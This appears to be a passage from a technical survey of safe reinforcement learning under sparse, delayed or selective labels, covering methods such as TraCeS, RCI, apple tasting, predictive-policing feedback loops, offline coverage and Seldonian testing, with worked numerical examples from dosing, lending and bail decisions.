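In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use labels that show only whether a trajectory is still acceptable at a given point. They do not assume that the limit is known or that individual steps are unsafe in themselves, but they do assume that a violation is permanent, as it would be if a patient's accumulated toxicity passed some unknown ceiling.

Their neural network reads the trajectory and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet. Suppose this probability is 0.98 after Monday's dose, 0.95 after Tuesday's, 0.38 after Wednesday's and 0.36 after Thursday's. Wednesday's factor is 0.38/0.95, or 0.4, and the others are all close to 1. TraCeS takes the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step, which turns the product into a sum:

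0.02 + 0.03 + 0.92 + 0.05 = 1.02 = −log 0.36.

Wednesday gets 90% of the total cost. Any CMDP algorithm can now limit the expected sum. To make at least 90% of trajectories acceptable, Low and colleagues set the limit at −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets this limit has an average predicted probability of at least 0.9. The true share of acceptable trajectories may be lower if the network's predictions are wrong.

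Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, each with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost.

| Method | What it knew | Tasks with average cost within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 7 of 12 |
| PID multiplier | Costs and limit | 11 of 12 |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 |
| Network that estimates a cost and a threshold | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

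RLSF had a much lower cost than TraCeS on five of the eight tasks that both could run, which fits RLSF's tendency to overestimate danger. TraCeS stayed closer to the limit, with an average cost of 24.1 on Walker2d and 24.7 on BallRun. These averages do not show whether TraCeS met its goal of keeping 90% of trajectories acceptable.

The labels in these tests were also less sparse than the term "trajectory-level" suggests. Most tasks had a label every 20 steps, or 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. With 5,000 labelled episodes and only one label at the end of each, the average cost was within the limit on Ant and CarRun but rose to 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, a 5% labelling error rate raised the cost on Hopper from 18.0 to 33.9, although the other three tasks stayed within the limit. At a 20% error rate, three of the four tasks exceeded it.

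In one test, a human annotator marked whether the simulated HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories per run, the HalfCheetah stayed upright in 67% of trials with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler network. Each figure comes from only 30 trials.

### Differences between successive predictions

Both methods can ask for new labels while they learn. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed dataset in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. Their labels come from stop-feedback, where a supervisor or an automatic monitor halts an episode at its first unsafe step. An episode's total cost C is 1 if it was stopped and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation.

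The method (RCI) trains a network to predict C from the states and actions so far. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and the last step's cost also includes the remaining prediction error. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction after the fourth dose.

| Day | Prediction after the dose | Change | Final correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
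| Wednesday | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Thursday | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The costs add up to 1, the same as the original label. This is no accident. If Ĉ₁ to Ĉ₄ are the four predictions, the total is

(Ĉ₁ − 0) + (Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁) + (Ĉ₃ − Ĉ₂) + (Ĉ₄ − Ĉ₃) + (C − Ĉ₄) = C.

Every prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only C remains (a telescoping sum). The total is C however bad the predictions are, and their accuracy affects only how useful the redistribution is. A network that always predicted zero, for example, would leave the whole cost on Thursday, where it started. Some of the redistributed costs can be negative. If the predictions for a patient without a reaction were 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the costs would be 0.1, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.15, which add up to zero.

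Gelo and colleagues conclude that the original and the redistributed costs allow the same policies and have the same best policy. Their proof uses plain sums, but their CMDP discounts later costs, and so does their learning algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original cost of 1 on Thursday has a discounted value of 0.9³, or 0.73. The redistributed costs have a discounted value of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.3 = 0.81,

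because redistribution moves cost to earlier days, which count for more. If every week went like this one, the policy would meet a discounted limit of 0.75 by the original costs and break it by the redistributed ones. The theorem therefore needs undiscounted costs. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, who introduced the technique for delayed rewards, assume a discount factor of 1 for their learning algorithms. With discounting, one could predict the discounted total and divide the change at step t by γᵗ, which restores the equality. But this multiplies prediction errors late in a long episode, by about 150 at step 500 when γ is 0.99.

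The redistributed cost of a step also depends on earlier steps. Wednesday's cost is 0.5 because Tuesday's prediction was 0.2, so another patient in the same condition on Wednesday could get a different cost for the same dose. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ideal redistribution generally breaks the Markov property for this reason. To address this, TraCeS gives the policy and the cost estimator a summary of the trajectory so far. The augmented data that RCI passes to its learning algorithm contain only the state, action, reward and redistributed cost.

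Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes for each of two simulated environments. In HighwayEnv, a car has to keep at least 0.2 units away from other vehicles. In Safe-FetchReach, a robot arm has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. The data came from policies optimised for reward, not safety, although the data for the main driving test also included random behaviour. All the methods used the same offline algorithm with different costs. One baseline ignored costs, another used the original label at the stopping point, and a third used a classifier that estimated the probability that a step belonged to an unsafe episode or ended one.

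RCI cut violations roughly fivefold across the two environments. Gelo and colleagues show the individual rates in bar charts, where RCI's rates are lower than those of both baselines that use costs. They found no statistically significant loss of reward in the driving task (p = 0.35), but with so few runs they could easily have missed a moderate loss.

The way they chose policies makes the absolute rates look better than a user should expect. For each method, they trained three policies at each of five cost limits, then evaluated the policy with the fewest violations over 1,000 new episodes, using the true safety labels. Every method had this advantage, so comparing them is still informative. But a hospital with only a fixed set of records could not find the safest of 15 policies this way without trying them on patients or in a trustworthy simulator.

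The driving task also included two tests of label noise. One moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction, and the other gave 20% of the episodes the wrong label. Violations rose less for RCI than for the two baselines that use costs. Moving a label leaves the total unchanged, and the network estimates where risk begins to rise by averaging over many episodes.

Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their costs reflect statistical associations and may not identify the actions that cause harm. For example, if doctors order an extra blood test whenever a patient looks unwell, the predicted risk jumps when the test appears in the record. The test then receives a large cost, and a policy trained on these costs may learn to avoid testing. The telescoping sum does not prevent this, because it constrains only the total.

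### Choosing what to label

If experts can review only some of the data, the learner has to choose which. RLSF selects trajectories that contain enough states with no previous feedback, so it makes fewer queries as the policy stabilises. In one comparison, it used about 1,950 queries and gave better results than choosing 2,000 trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. TraCeS selects the trajectories whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, it met the cost limit on all 12 tasks, while random selection failed to meet it on two.

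In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study the choice of what to label in isolation, for rewards in a fixed dataset. They label a limited number of states, fill in the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible reward, and learn a policy from the completed data. One strategy samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the data, and another samples all states with equal probability. A guided strategy starts with frequent states and gradually moves towards those that lead to the most valuable state found so far. With half of the states labelled, the average returns were as follows.

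| Task | By frequency | Equally | Guided | Best choice of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 15.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −166 | −1,236 | −133 | −75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

No strategy was best in every case. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a bottleneck that rarely appears in the data, so sampling by frequency tends to miss it. In CliffWalk, equal sampling did far worse than the other strategies. Sampling by frequency generally worked well when there were few labels, and the guided strategy usually did well when there were many.

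The learner can make better choices about which states to label if it can test policies along the way. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 would take about 126 trillion tests. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, takes at most 1,250 tests and came close to the best result. However, each test measures true performance by running a policy trained on incomplete labels. If the missing labels concern harm, some of those policies will be dangerous.

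Chaudhari and colleagues also found that many of the states in the best selections were on the route to a high reward, or close enough to it to help the agent recover from a wrong turn. Where there were traps, the best selections included them early, even with a small budget. This matters for safety because the method gives unlabelled states a default value, and if that value is zero, an unlabelled trap looks harmless.

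A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), trains a reward model on the labels and uses it to estimate the missing rewards. It selects states to label if the model is uncertain about them and the agent can reach states that currently look valuable from them. In its experiments, this method reached strong performance with fewer labels than competing strategies. Its analysis focuses on reducing uncertainty in the states that the best policy visits, so the method is designed for finding reward and does not bound harm in other states.

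Labels selected for training cannot simply be reused to estimate how often harm occurs. If a clinic reviews its most worrying cases, it will find a higher rate of reactions than in the clinic as a whole. Finding no reactions in 59 mostly routine cases, meanwhile, does not support a 5% upper bound on the rate for all patients. That bound requires a random sample, or weights that correct for how the cases were selected.

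In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use separate sets of labels to learn a safety score and to choose its threshold. They first train a model to score trajectories for safety, using comparisons in which a labeller says which of two short clips is safer. They then draw 200 trajectories at random and ask only whether each exceeded its cost budget. They use these answers to set a score threshold, and train a policy to imitate the trajectories above it. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of trajectories are unsafe. For instance, if 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories score in the top 15%, that selection can be certified only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

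The procedure certified a selection on four of 15 simulated robot tasks. On the other 11, it returned a conservative selection marked as uncertified. The resulting policies had average costs within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same number as policies that imitated only safe trajectories, chosen by labeling every trajectory. But the certificate covers only the training data, and a policy may behave differently from the trajectories it imitates. The certificate also allows far more harm than the clinic could accept. Even if all 200 random labels were clean, they would show with 95% confidence only that the unsafe share of the whole record was below about 1.5%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 clean labels.

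## Outcomes observed only for some decisions

An expert can label any recorded trajectory, but nobody can label a refused loan, because the applicant never had the chance to repay it. Similarly, a court sees whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named such outcomes "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). This kind of data is also called one-sided feedback, because only one of the two decisions produces an outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden, such as a disease in an untested patient, from labels that exist only after acceptance, such as repayment.

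### What a refusal hides

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner observes an outcome for every action it takes. Bechavod and Roth (2022) explain in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* that one-sided feedback gives more information than this after an acceptance and less after a refusal. When an approved borrower defaults, the lender learns both that approval was a mistake and that refusal would have been right. After a refusal, the lender learns the result of neither decision, but still bears the cost if the refusal was wrong.

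Labels missing at random are a milder problem. *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (Guinet, Amin and Jaillet, 2023) studies bandits in which feedback on action a arrives with probability pₐ, regardless of the outcome. Regret over T rounds is then of order √(DT), ignoring logarithms, where D is the sum of 1/pₐ over all actions. If the clinic hears back from half of its standard-dose patients and a quarter of its high-dose patients, D rises from 2, its value when every patient reports, to 6, and the regret bound grows by a factor of 1.7. The clinic can still make up for the lost reports by treating more patients, whereas a lender cannot learn how many refused applicants would have repaid by refusing more of them.

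The accepted cases may also be unrepresentative of everyone else. Suppose 90% of one group of applicants would repay a loan and 60% of another. A lender that accepts only the safest members of the second group could record a 90% repayment rate in both, so its data would not show the difference. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that a policy trained to reduce the measured disparity can learn to hide the true disparity in this way. Retraining on accepted cases can also make a model overconfident. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom have good outcomes, so each retraining pushes its single parameter to the largest value allowed.

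### A lender that stops too early

Suppose a lender gains $200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $800 on a default. It breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. In one group of applicants the true rate is 90%, so each loan earns $100 on average. But three of the first ten borrowers default, which has a 6% chance of happening. The lender estimates the rate at 70%, expects to lose $100 on each further loan and stops lending to the group. As with the dose that the clinic abandoned too early, the lender then collects no new data that could correct the estimate. For every 1,000 later applicants, the lender forgoes $100,000, and 900 people who would have repaid get no loan.

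If the lender keeps approving 5% of the group's applicants at random, the estimate rises above 80% after an average of 12 more loans, including 1.2 defaults. At a 5% approval rate, making 12 loans takes an average of 240 applicants. Another default may push the estimate below 80% again, but the random approvals continue, so the lender can still correct an error.

The lender doesn't know in advance that it was wrong. If it keeps approving only 5% of 1,000 applicants, the expected results are as follows.

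| True repayment rate | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 | $5,000 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 | −$5,000 |

The lender recovers the cost of exploration if the estimate was too low. If the estimate was right, exploration costs the lender $5 per applicant, and 15 people default who would otherwise have had no debt.

### Apple tasting

In the "apple tasting" model, the learner sees a case each round, predicts 1 or 0, and sees the true label only if it predicted 1, just as someone sorting apples finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Bechavod and Roth trace the model to a 2000 paper by Helmbold and colleagues. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a class of prediction rules learnable if some algorithm's expected regret against the best rule in the class grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

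The problem is easiest when one rule in the class is always right. Suppose a lender has eight candidate rules and knows that one of them is perfect. It can approve an applicant whenever any remaining rule recommends approval. It then never refuses a good borrower, so its only mistakes are bad loans. Each default eliminates at least one rule, so it makes at most seven mistakes. With full feedback, it could follow the majority of the remaining rules, and each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, for a maximum of three. One-sided feedback therefore raises the maximum by four in this example.

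This strategy needs no randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves more generally that any class learnable in the easiest standard online setting is also learnable by a deterministic algorithm with apple-tasting feedback. Its bounds on mistakes hold with certainty, not just on average. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can also choose the order of the cases, as a lender with a stack of applications could. When no rule is perfect, the learner can no longer discard a rule after a default, because even good rules approve some borrowers who default.

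### When to stop accepting

How many bad outcomes should a decision-maker accept before it gives up? Dennis Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, answers this for applicants with no recorded differences between them. An accepted applicant brings a reward of 1 − c after a success and −c after a failure, and a refusal brings zero. With c = 0.8 and a unit of $1,000, these are the lender's payoffs above. The lender's knowledge consists of the number of outcomes n and the share of successes p̂, both of which can include some imaginary earlier loans that represent its initial beliefs. The best achievable total, with later rewards discounted by γ, is

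V(n, p̂) = max{ 0, p̂ − c + γ[ p̂ V(n+1, p̂₊) + (1 − p̂) V(n+1, p̂₋) ] },

where p̂₊ and p̂₋ are the updated shares after a success and a failure. The zero is the value of stopping. Nothing changes after a refusal, so if refusing is best once, it is best for ever.

Wei proves that the best policy accepts everyone while p̂ is above a threshold, and that the threshold rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. The threshold is lower early on because a loan also gives the lender information, which is most useful when the lender has little of it.

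A version with only two possible repayment rates shows the effect. Suppose the lender initially thought 70% and 90% equally likely. After three defaults in ten loans, it gives the 90% rate a probability of 18%, and expects to lose $65 on the next loan. The lender could make up to ten more loans, stopping at the first default, and lend to everyone from then on if there is none. With γ = 0.99, this rule has an expected value of about $200, so it is better than stopping immediately.

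The rule is less good for applicants. Even if the true repayment rate is 90%, there is a 65% chance of a default among the next ten loans, after which the whole group permanently loses access. More patient rules would make this error less often, but discounting can still make the risk optimal for the lender. When Wei maximised the undiscounted average over an unlimited future, every optimal policy kept a positive probability of acceptance whatever the evidence. Such an average ignores any temporary loss. Neither objective includes the harm that refusal does to the applicant. Wei sets this harm to zero because the data cannot reveal how it depends on whether the applicant would have repaid.

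### Comparing an algorithm with lenient and strict judges

If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant whom the judge detained, the record contains no outcome to check the recommendation against. Lakkaraju and colleagues make use of the fact that some judges release more people than others. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge's cases, which have the fewest missing outcomes, and uses the algorithm to choose which of the defendants released by that judge to detain.

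Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them reoffend. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and 12 reoffend. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 releases by risk and detains the 20 riskiest. If ten of those 20 reoffended after the lenient judge released them, the other 70 include eight who reoffended. At the same release rate, the algorithm's failure rate is 8% of all cases, compared with 12% for the stricter judge.

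The comparison requires courts to assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so. If the lenient judge gets mostly minor offences, the algorithm will look better than it is. *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that shift rotations can make assignment as good as random. It also describes a related technique that uses judges' leniency to estimate the effects of their decisions. This technique requires that assignment affect outcomes only through the decision being studied. A judge who also imposed closer supervision on released defendants would violate that condition. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats random assignment in the same way and calls earlier uses of multiple decision-makers largely heuristic.

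Even with random assignment, it is unknown what the ten people the lenient judge detained would have done if released. Contraction keeps all ten in detention. If the algorithm, choosing freely among all 100 people, would release five of the ten and 65 others, and seven of those 65 reoffended, its failure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 12%, depending on how many of the five would have reoffended. At 12%, it would be no better than the stricter judge.

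A randomised trial can remove this ambiguity when humans make the decisions in both arms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for such trials. Let ℓ be the cost of refusing a borrower who would have repaid, relative to the cost of a default. Between two groups of loan officers, one with AI assistance and one without,

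difference in average cost = (1 + ℓ) × difference in failure rate − ℓ × difference in acceptance rate.

The formula can be used without knowing outcomes for refused applicants. Randomisation gives both groups the same expected number of people who would repay, so if one group has more repayments, it must have refused fewer good borrowers. Suppose assistance raises approvals from 70% to 75% of all applicants and defaults from 8% to 8.5%. With the lender's payoffs, ℓ is 0.25, and the average cost per applicant falls by the equivalent of 0.00625 defaults, or $5.

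For an algorithm that has never made live decisions, the data give only a range for its performance. When the data come from one group of officers, the range's width is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the algorithm would approve. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining repayments from one arm of the trial with defaults from the other. D'Amour says this gives a tighter range than a comparison with the most lenient system alone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets a range in general, but it obtains exact answers by assuming that labels are missing at random among people with the same recorded features and that every such group has some chance of acceptance.

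### Feedback in predictive policing

A police department that sends patrols where it has recorded crime will record more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day the department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

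Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and on 11% of visits to the other. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send the patrol to the second neighbourhood on 52% of days. In the urn model, the second neighbourhood's share tends towards 100%, because it gains both from the higher crime rate and from every earlier increase in patrols. If the rates are equal, the shares settle at a level that depends on early luck. If the urn also starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

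With such similar rates, however, the urn approaches its limit very slowly. Starting from equal numbers, the total number of balls would have to grow about 55-billion-fold before the ratio reached ten to one. Software that always picks the area with the highest prediction can reach that limit much faster. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a simulation by the European Union's rights agency in which crime was the same everywhere. A simple probabilistic model preserved the initial bias, as the urn does with equal rates, while a machine-learning model sent all the police to one district after 40 weeks.

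Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by dropping some of the discovered crimes before they reach the urn. The department keeps each record from one neighbourhood with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of the balls. If patrols spend 800 days in the 11% area and 200 in the 10% area, they discover 88 crimes in the first and 20 in the second. Keeping 20% of the 88 and 80% of the 20 leaves 17.6 and 16 on average, which restores the true ratio of 1.1 to 1. Dropping records this way is a form of importance weighting, and it works only while patrols still visit both areas.

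Residents' reports help too, because they don't depend on where the patrols go. In the urn model, if reports match the true rates and add about twice as many balls as discoveries do, the second area's share settles near 54%. Ensign and colleagues likewise conclude that reports can weaken the feedback but cannot eliminate it without their correction. They found the same loop in a simulation with data from Oakland, California. Their correction assumes that discoveries measure crime equally well in both areas. If officers make arrests more readily in one area, the corrected data will still overstate its crime rate.

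### Censoring caused by a prediction

Sometimes a decision hides only part of the outcome. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, consider a cloud provider that predicts demand and sets its server capacity accordingly. The provider sees the exact demand when it is below capacity, but in a shortage it learns only that demand was higher than capacity.

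Ignoring the shortages biases the estimate downwards, because they are the cases with the highest demand. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens even if the learner mixes complete historical data with the new data. If a share ρ of the data comes from the current system with capacity A, the learner's estimate of average demand tends to

(1 − ρ) E[D] + ρ E[D | D ≤ A],

where D is demand. This is below the true average E[D] whenever shortages occur. Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, capacity starts at the true average of 0.5, and ρ is one half. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. If the provider sets capacity to that level, more periods end in shortage and the next estimate is 0.344. Capacity settles at one third, with shortages two-thirds of the time. Without the historical data, it would halve at every step.

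The proposed remedy, PIC-RL, uses the expected demand given that a shortage occurred. In the example, this is 0.75 at a capacity of 0.5, and averaging it with the 0.25 from the other periods gives the correct 0.5. The method also raises the penalty with each consecutive shortage, which pushes capacity up until demand is fully observed again. On demand records from Alibaba, it reduced service degradation by up to 50% compared with competing methods. But after a shortage, the operator at least knows that demand exceeded capacity, while a lender who refuses a loan learns nothing about whether the borrower would have repaid. The proof that the penalty pushes in the right direction also assumes normally distributed demand.

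### Experimenting on applicants

A cloud provider can test extra capacity without asking anyone's permission, but a lender or court that explores puts some people at risk of harm to improve decisions about later applicants or defendants. If the group's true repayment rate is 70%, about 15 of the 50 exploratory borrowers will default, which may damage their credit. If a court releases a defendant in order to learn, the defendant may harm someone else.

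Refusing everyone also harms people, including the 900 good borrowers in the example, though their losses never appear in the data. Because refusals yield no outcomes, a court can explore only by releasing some extra people and never needs to detain anyone at random.

One reply to the objection is to limit the number of exploratory loans. If the lender stops after 50, it expects to lose $5,000 at a repayment rate of 70% and can lose at most $40,000. But this cap does not reduce the risk to each borrower, so the lender would still need to limit individual risk, as in safe exploration with bandits.

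Consent partly answers the objection when the person who consents is the one at risk. A borrower can accept a loan after the lender explains the odds of default, although a borrower with no other source of money may have little choice. A defendant will usually agree to release, but possible victims have no say.

A lender could also randomise only near the decision boundary. At an estimated repayment rate of 78%, a loan loses $20 on average, so the lender can make five times as many loans as at 70% for the same expected loss. However, a band from 75% to 85% would still exclude the group in the example, whose estimate is 70%. The lender can avoid this by defining the boundary by uncertainty. After seven repayments in ten loans, the two-standard-error interval runs from 41% to 99%, so the lender cannot yet rule out that the group is profitable. After 700 repayments in 1,000 loans, it runs from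 67% to 73%, and the lender would learn little from further loans.

Random approval also raises a question of fairness between applicants. Bechavod and Roth require similar people to have similar probabilities of acceptance, and a panel of human auditors judges who is similar. A lender that approves everyone in the excluded group with the same 5% probability meets this requirement within the group, even though some members are approved and others rejected. It may violate the requirement between groups if it approves everyone in another group that the auditors consider similar to the excluded one.

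Some methods avoid new experiments. The trials that D'Amour describes leave every live decision to a human. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in missing labels where experts consistently agree, which works if their agreement comes from expertise. But if all the loan officers had refused the group in the example because of the same ten early loans, the method would label the group's members as defaulters and make the lender's mistake harder to correct.

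## Data that do not cover what the new policy does

A policy learned from records may take actions that the old policy rarely or never took, and the records then contain little or no evidence about the results. A refused loan is an extreme case, because the records can't show whether it would have been repaid. Evidence can be missing in this way even when the records include every cause that influenced both the actions and the outcomes.

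### Coverage for one decision and for sequences

For a single decision, coverage means that in every context, the old policy could have taken any action the new one might take. Importance weighting requires the same condition. The largest ratio π(a | x)/β(a | x), called C here, measures how poor the coverage is. If the clinic's old policy gave the high dose with probability 0.2, C is 2.5 for the coin-flip policy and 5 for a policy that gives everyone the high dose. If the old policy never gave the high dose to patients over 80 and the new one would, C is infinite.

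In a sequence, the new policy also has to reach familiar states. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, assume that some finite C satisfies

d^π(s, a) ≤ C · d^β(s, a)  for every state s and action a,

where d^π and d^β are the occupancy measures of the new and the old policy, scaled to add up to 1.

Coverage falls quickly as the sequence of decisions gets longer. Suppose the old policy chose each patient's treatment by coin toss every morning for ten days, and the new policy follows a fixed plan. The old policy's choice matches the plan with probability 1/2 each day, so on average only one patient in 1,024 received the whole plan, or about 10 in 10,000. Even if none of those ten had a reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on the plan's reaction rate would be 26%.

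An analyst can sometimes do better by estimating each day separately and adding up the results. If the dose does not affect the patient's condition the next morning, the analyst can use every record that matches the plan on a given day. About 5,000 of the 10,000 records do, so C is only 2, although hardly anyone followed the whole plan. But if the drug accumulates in the body, the state has to include the earlier doses. Only one patient in 1,024 receives ten high doses in a row, so C is 1,024 again for a plan of high doses.

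No algorithm can avoid this in general. Imagine two drugs that differ in only one respect: ten high doses in a row are harmless with the first and always cause a reaction with the second. Unless the record includes a patient who had ten in a row, both drugs produce the same data. Any rule for judging the plan must then give the same answer, or the same probability of each answer, for both. With H days and n patients, the rule is therefore wrong for at least one of the drugs with probability at least

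½ (1 − 2^(−H))ⁿ.

To keep this below 5%, a clinic needs at least 2,357 patients for a ten-day plan and 2.4 million for a 20-day plan. The bound assumes that each day's dose under the old policy was decided by a fair coin toss and that harm depends on the whole sequence of doses.

Yang and colleagues give an upper bound on how far a learned policy's cost can exceed the limit. It is proportional to √C / ((1 − γ)² √n), where n is now the number of recorded steps, so a policy with four times the C needs four times as much data for the same bound. The bound also grows with the size of the neural network. It is much too loose to certify a policy. With their discount factor of 0.995, perfect coverage, a million records, a three-layer network of 20,000 weights and a constant of 1, it permits an excess of about 31,000, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. Yang and colleagues acknowledge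 that such bounds may be loose and that C is hard to estimate. Their proof also replaces an average error with a worst-case error, which the coverage assumption alone does not justify.

### Effective sample size

Importance weighting makes some records count more than others. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

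where wᵢ is the weight of record i. In the clinic's 1,000 records, the coin-flip policy gives 800 patients a weight of 0.625 and 200 a weight of 2.5, for an effective sample size of 640. For the all-high policy it is 200, the number of high doses in the record. For the ten-day plan, 10,000 records are worth about ten.

More of the data remain useful when the new policy stays closer to the old one. If the old policy gave the high dose with probability 0.5 each day and the new one gives it with probability 0.7, then 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 2,270 after ten days, 120 after 30 days, and less than one after 100 days.

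A large effective sample size does not prove that coverage is good. Suppose the old policy gave the high dose with probability 0.001. More than a third of all data sets of 1,000 patients would then contain no high doses. For the coin-flip policy, every record in such a data set has a weight of about 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,000. Yet the coin-flip policy would give half of its patients the high dose, which no patient in the data received. The problem is visible in the sum of the weights, which should be close to 1,000 but is only about 500.

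### Extrapolation and the choice of the best estimate

A model can predict outcomes for actions that are missing from the data, but those predictions depend on its assumptions. The resulting mistakes are called extrapolation errors. Optimisation makes them worse, because a learner that picks the action with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one that the model overestimates.

The same thing happens when data are merely sparse. Suppose ten unusual doses all have a true reaction rate of 8%, and each was given to ten patients. The chance that a particular dose shows no reactions is 43%, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 99.7%. A learner that picks the dose with the lowest observed rate will almost certainly pick one that appears to cause no reactions.

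In sequential problems, errors also spread backwards in time. The estimated harm from Monday's dose includes the estimated harm from the best choice on Tuesday, so underestimating Tuesday's harm makes Monday's dose look safer too. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, note that searching all possible actions for the safest one leads to underestimates of danger. Like several recent methods, theirs avoids this search by fitting a value that gives more weight to the safest actions in the record, without evaluating actions that nobody took.

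### Pessimism about reward and cost

The safe bandit algorithms are pessimistic about costs but optimistic about rewards. An offline learner cannot correct an overestimated reward by trying the action, so it needs a lower confidence bound on reward as well as an upper bound on cost.

Suppose a clinic recorded the benefit of a new dose for 1,000 patients but checked only 20 of them for severe reactions, and found none. The average benefit is 0.8, with a 95% lower bound of 0.76. A learner that is pessimistic only about reward would choose this dose over the standard one, whose benefit is 0.6. But the 95% upper bound on the reaction rate is 13.9%, so a learner that is also pessimistic about reactions would reject the new dose if the rate had to stay below 5%.

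Keswani and colleagues use a rough version of both bounds. They train two networks to predict reward and two to predict danger, then take the lower reward prediction and the higher danger prediction. This helps when the networks disagree, but two networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake about an action missing from those records.

Pessimism also reduces the coverage a learner needs. An ordinary learner can fail because it overestimates a single bad action, so it needs data on every action it might choose. A pessimistic learner avoids actions with little data, so it mainly needs good coverage of one safe policy that performs well.

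Many offline algorithms also keep the new policy close to the old one, usually by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. This keeps the policy where estimates are more reliable, but it does not guarantee safety. If 3.2% of patients had a reaction during ten days under the old policy, and the new policy has a 1% chance of departing from it each day, 9.6% of patients will experience at least one departure. Without further evidence, the new reaction rate could be as high as 12.8%. If the old policy was unsafe, staying close to it also preserves much of the harm.

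### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Pessimistic training does not certify the policy that comes out of it. The Seldonian approach, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2019, adds a separate test. The name comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate policy with a high estimated reward that seems likely to pass the test.
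3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Suppose the old policy tossed a fair coin for every patient. In the held-out part, 1,000 patients happened to receive the dose that the candidate would have chosen, and 40 of them had a severe reaction. Because a coin picked the doses, these patients are a fair sample of how the candidate would perform. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a 95% upper bound of

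0.04 + √(log 20 / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.079.

The observed rate of 4% is below the 5% limit, but the upper bound is 7.9%, so the test returns "no solution found". With this bound and the same observed rate, the candidate would need data from about 15,000 patients to pass. An exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes is much tighter, at about 5.2%, but the candidate would still narrowly fail. With 80 reactions among 2,000 patients, the exact bound falls to 4.8% and the candidate passes.

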